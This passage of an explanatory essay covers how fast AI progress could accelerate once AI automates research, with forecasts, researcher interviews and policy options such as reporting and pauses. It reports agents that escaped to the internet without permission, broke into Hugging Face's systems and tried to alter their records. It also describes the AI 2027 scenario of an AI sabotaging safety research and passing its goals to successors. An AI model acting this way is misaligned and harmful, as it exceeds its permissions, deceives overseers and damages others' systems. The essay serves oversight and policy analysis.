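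Hanson has been closer to the truth about competition so far. Building the best models takes billions of dollars and vast amounts of human writing, and several companies still have models of similar ability. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, estimated in mid-2026 that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones.

Yudkowsky was closer to right about how AI would work. One general learning method, based on fairly few ideas, produces models that can do mathematics, law and programming, and developers hand-code very little of that knowledge. Leading companies also keep their best methods secret instead of trading them.

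Their main disagreement is still unresolved because it concerns what happens once AI can do research without people. Close competition before then is only weak evidence about what would follow.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden simulated the period after full automation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and that the company's computing power stops growing. Three inputs largely determine the result.

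The first is the immediate jump in the pace of software progress. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They base this partly on a survey of only five AI researchers, whose guesses for the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

The second input is r, the returns to research, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. This gives about a 60% chance that progress keeps speeding up after the initial jump. The third is how much more efficient software can become before it reaches a limit, an estimated 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times. In the simulation, r falls as software approaches that limit.

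The table gives the approximate chances of compressing several years of AI progress, at its recent pace, into a much shorter time.

| Amount of progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

The initial jump in the speed of software progress could be enough to produce three years of overall AI progress in one. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of overall progress equal six years of software progress. Software would have to improve six times as fast for a year, with no further acceleration. Ten years of progress in one would require software to improve twenty times as fast on average, so the initial jump would have to be near the top of its range or progress would have to speed up a great deal afterwards.

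The simulation leaves out new chips, which would make progress faster, and pauses for safety tests, which would make it slower. It also assumes that labour and experiment compute can replace each other fairly well. If they can't, both the initial jump and any later acceleration would be smaller. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers.

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect "a century in a decade", meaning a hundred years of progress in technology as a whole within ten years. By their estimate, the efficiency of AI models rises tenfold a year and the computing power available to run them rises 2.5-fold, so AI's research effort could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, and at that rate it would take a century to grow fiftyfold. Once AI's research effort matched the human total,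 it could grow that much in about 15 months.

This argument requires only that current trends last until AI does as much research as people, not that AI progress accelerates. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this added research effort to produce much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

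AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes a faster take-off. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, and how much AI at each level would speed up the work. The dates below are their median estimates, assuming that AI can do all the coding in AI research by March 2027 and that training compute does not grow.

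| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence at every mental task | April 2028 | 2,000 times | – |

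In the second row, for example, AI speeds up the work 25-fold at first and 250-fold by the end. With an average speedup of about 60-fold, 19 years of work would take just under four months. These figures depend heavily on judgement, and the 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

Lifland summarises the story in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. China steals a leading American company's model, which intensifies the race between the two countries. The company's AI improves itself and becomes misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend. When staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

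In one ending, the race continues. The AIs train successors to share their goals, gain control of the economy and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company uses a lead of a few months to switch to a safer design, which happens to work. Lifland says the team also tried to write an ending with a longer slowdown but couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic.

AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) moved the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later. The old model had assumed that doubling the pace of research would permanently double the pace of progress, even as ideas got harder to find.

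The new model also has a slower median take-off. Part of the model concerns "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the median case, if only AI's research taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In the old model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. Doublings still got faster in 38% of the new simulations. Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within one year, and a 60% chance within three years.

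In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was advancing 70–90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027. The group also began accounting for the time needed to train new models, which lowered its estimate of how likely very fast take-offs are.

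These dates are very sensitive to assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one assumption about how time horizons grow could move the group's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Partly because of this problem, the group has since given more weight to uplift, but its estimates of uplift draw on surveys in which staff judge their own productivity.

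### The case for a gradual course or a stall

In June 2026, Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, AI mostly stops improving, but people spread existing systems through the economy. In the second, AI companies become steadily more productive while people still choose research directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends on computing power and how efficiently they use it.

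The company thinks the second future is the most likely and a stall is improbable, because every ability it measures is still following the trend. This is weak evidence against a stall, since growth that later levels off can look exponential for a long time.

Progress could stall if more computing power and data do not produce good research judgement. AI might then need another idea as important as the Transformer. Progress could also stall if chips or electricity run short, or if investors lose patience.

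Progress could stall even after full automation. Forethought cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software-only explosion would make software more than about ten times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency doubles every three months, so a tenfold gain would ordinarily take ten months. If automation made progress eight times as fast, the same gain would take about five weeks.

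For take-off to be gradual, AI must speed up research only about as fast as the remaining work gets harder. Early signs of this appeared at Anthropic, where code review became backlogged and staff came up with more projects than they could pursue. Companies could keep removing such bottlenecks one at a time, and progress would stay fast without speeding up much.

Even if AI progress stalled, the technology would bring large changes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, took only weeks to find more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software, faster than people could fix them. But governments would have years to deal with a technology that was no longer changing quickly.

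The table compares the scenarios. The signs in the last column are not proof, but each would make its scenario more likely.

| Scenario | Speed | Main assumption | Sign to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Little further progress for years | AI needs a new idea, or chips, power or money run short | Abilities level off even as companies spend more on computing |
| Gradual course | Steady progress over many years | AI's help only just makes up for harder ideas and human bottlenecks | Uplift keeps rising, but AI progress does not get faster |
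| Century in a decade | Technology advances ten times as fast | AI research effort grows 25-fold a year after matching people's | Discoveries speed up in many fields outside AI |
| Davidson and Houlden's simulation | Probably at least three years of AI progress in one | Full automation makes software progress several times as fast | Software progress jumps while computing power stays nearly flat |
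| AI 2027 | About a year from automated coding to superintelligence | AI learns research judgement soon after it masters coding | AI invents training methods as good as the best human ones |
| Yudkowsky's view in 2008 | Weeks or hours | A few insights let one AI improve itself rapidly | One project pulls far ahead without more computing power |

Outsiders might miss several of these signs because companies use their newest models internally first. The last sign might also come too late for anyone to respond.

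### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons. One reason was that AI might produce plenty of research ideas without being able to tell which were good.

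Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through many small improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. This divide doesn't establish which side is right, because the interviewees suggested several explanations for it. Company staff see progress first-hand, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have to impress investors. Academic culture rewards scepticism, and some interviewees said that researchers who discussed an intelligence explosion risked their reputation or funding.

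The interviewees also disagreed about whether companies would release AI that could do AI research to the public. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep it for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or government.

The sample cannot show how common these views are among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many participants through papers on self-improvement, professional contacts or recommendations from other participants. People who worry about the subject were probably more likely to accept. The interviews also took place before the evidence of faster progress in 2026, which may have changed some participants' views.

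### What speed does to human control

People and institutions do not speed up just because technology does. In Forethought's example, the events of the last hundred years happen ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum.

Fast take-off would leave less time to test each model. A company cannot spend three months looking for faults in a model it plans to replace after two weeks, and some faults appear only after long use. Oversight already fails at today's pace. Chan and colleagues describe an incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. The agents set up a message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to alter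 the records of what they had done.

Faults could also pass from one model to the next. A misaligned AI that helps to train its successor could deliberately give it the same goals, as in AI 2027, or pass on a flaw that nobody had noticed. If tests had a 5% chance of missing a serious fault in each generation, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one got through over ten generations. People would have time to notice and repair the damage if those generations took ten years, but if they took ten weeks, AI systems with the fault might already be doing most of the research, and people might no longer understand it well enough to step in.

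Faster progress also turns a small lead into a large one. Suppose two companies are six months apart and software efficiency triples every year. The leader's software is about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's. If progress were ten times as fast, the same six-month lead would make it 243 times as efficient. A country that expected its rival to gain such an advantage might attack first or cut back on safety work to catch up. Theft and copying could narrow the gap, but a close race would leave each side less time for caution.

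AI could also speed up safety research. Claude agents have already done much better than two human researchers on one well-defined safety problem. If safety work sped up as much as the rest of AI research, developers could do as much of it for each new model as before, even though new models would come out more often. In cybersecurity, AI could find and fix flaws as quickly as other AIs exploited them. Chan and colleagues explain that defence is harder in biology because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines.

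Progress in safety is harder to measure than progress in capability. Developers can time a training program to see whether it runs faster, but they have no simple test for whether a model has a hidden goal. If the AI that does the safety research is misaligned, they may be unable to trust its results. A slower take-off would give them more chances to check its conclusions against how models behave in practice.

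### Reporting, speed limits and pauses

If take-off could outpace lawmaking, governments have to prepare their responses before they know whether they will need them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report how much research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and any incidents involving internal systems. Reports could also show how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and AI labour, which would help economists estimate r.

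Almost all the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favoured greater transparency. Reporting would do far less harm than a ban if an intelligence explosion never happens, but it doesn't slow AI development. A company could also choose metrics that make it look good, so Chan and colleagues suggest adding outside auditors, some of whom could be based at the companies.

Governments could go further by setting speed limits. They could cap how much AI abilities may increase in a given period, or allow further automation only after companies had adequate safeguards. They could also arrange with data centres to pause particular research programs in an emergency. One objection is that a government could use such powers to hold back every company except a favoured one. Another is that slowing development would postpone the benefits of AI, such as new medicines.

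Limits are also hard to define. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues said that the more precise a limit is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, a cap on test scores might miss an AI that was much better at research but no better at the tests. The interviewees disagreed about whether fixed "red lines" were a good idea, and some thought enforcing them would require unacceptable surveillance.

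Anthropic thinks the world should have the option of a temporary pause. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so and everyone could verify it. An agreement to pause would have to cover companies in several countries and settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking compliance would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. One company could pause on its own immediately, but Anthropic argues that this would mostly change who leads.

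If every company waits for the others to stop, none will, so it matters whether governments and companies develop ways to verify a pause before they need one. Verification systems for arms treaties took decades to build. A similar effort might finish in time in a gradual take-off, but not in one that lasted a year.

Anthropic also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, overall progress must be, or the company must expect it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argues that it already has, based on METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled.

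METR's estimates range from below two to well above two, so the evidence is compatible with either view. The threshold is useful because it measures the pace of progress instead of the amount of code AI writes. But Anthropic controls most of the data needed to decide whether it has crossed the threshold.

On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Many governments could support that goal, but "control" could mean anything from approving every new model to being able to switch one off. In a gradual take-off, countries would have time to work out the details. AI 2027's original timetable, in which superintelligence arrives in December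 2027, would leave them about a year.
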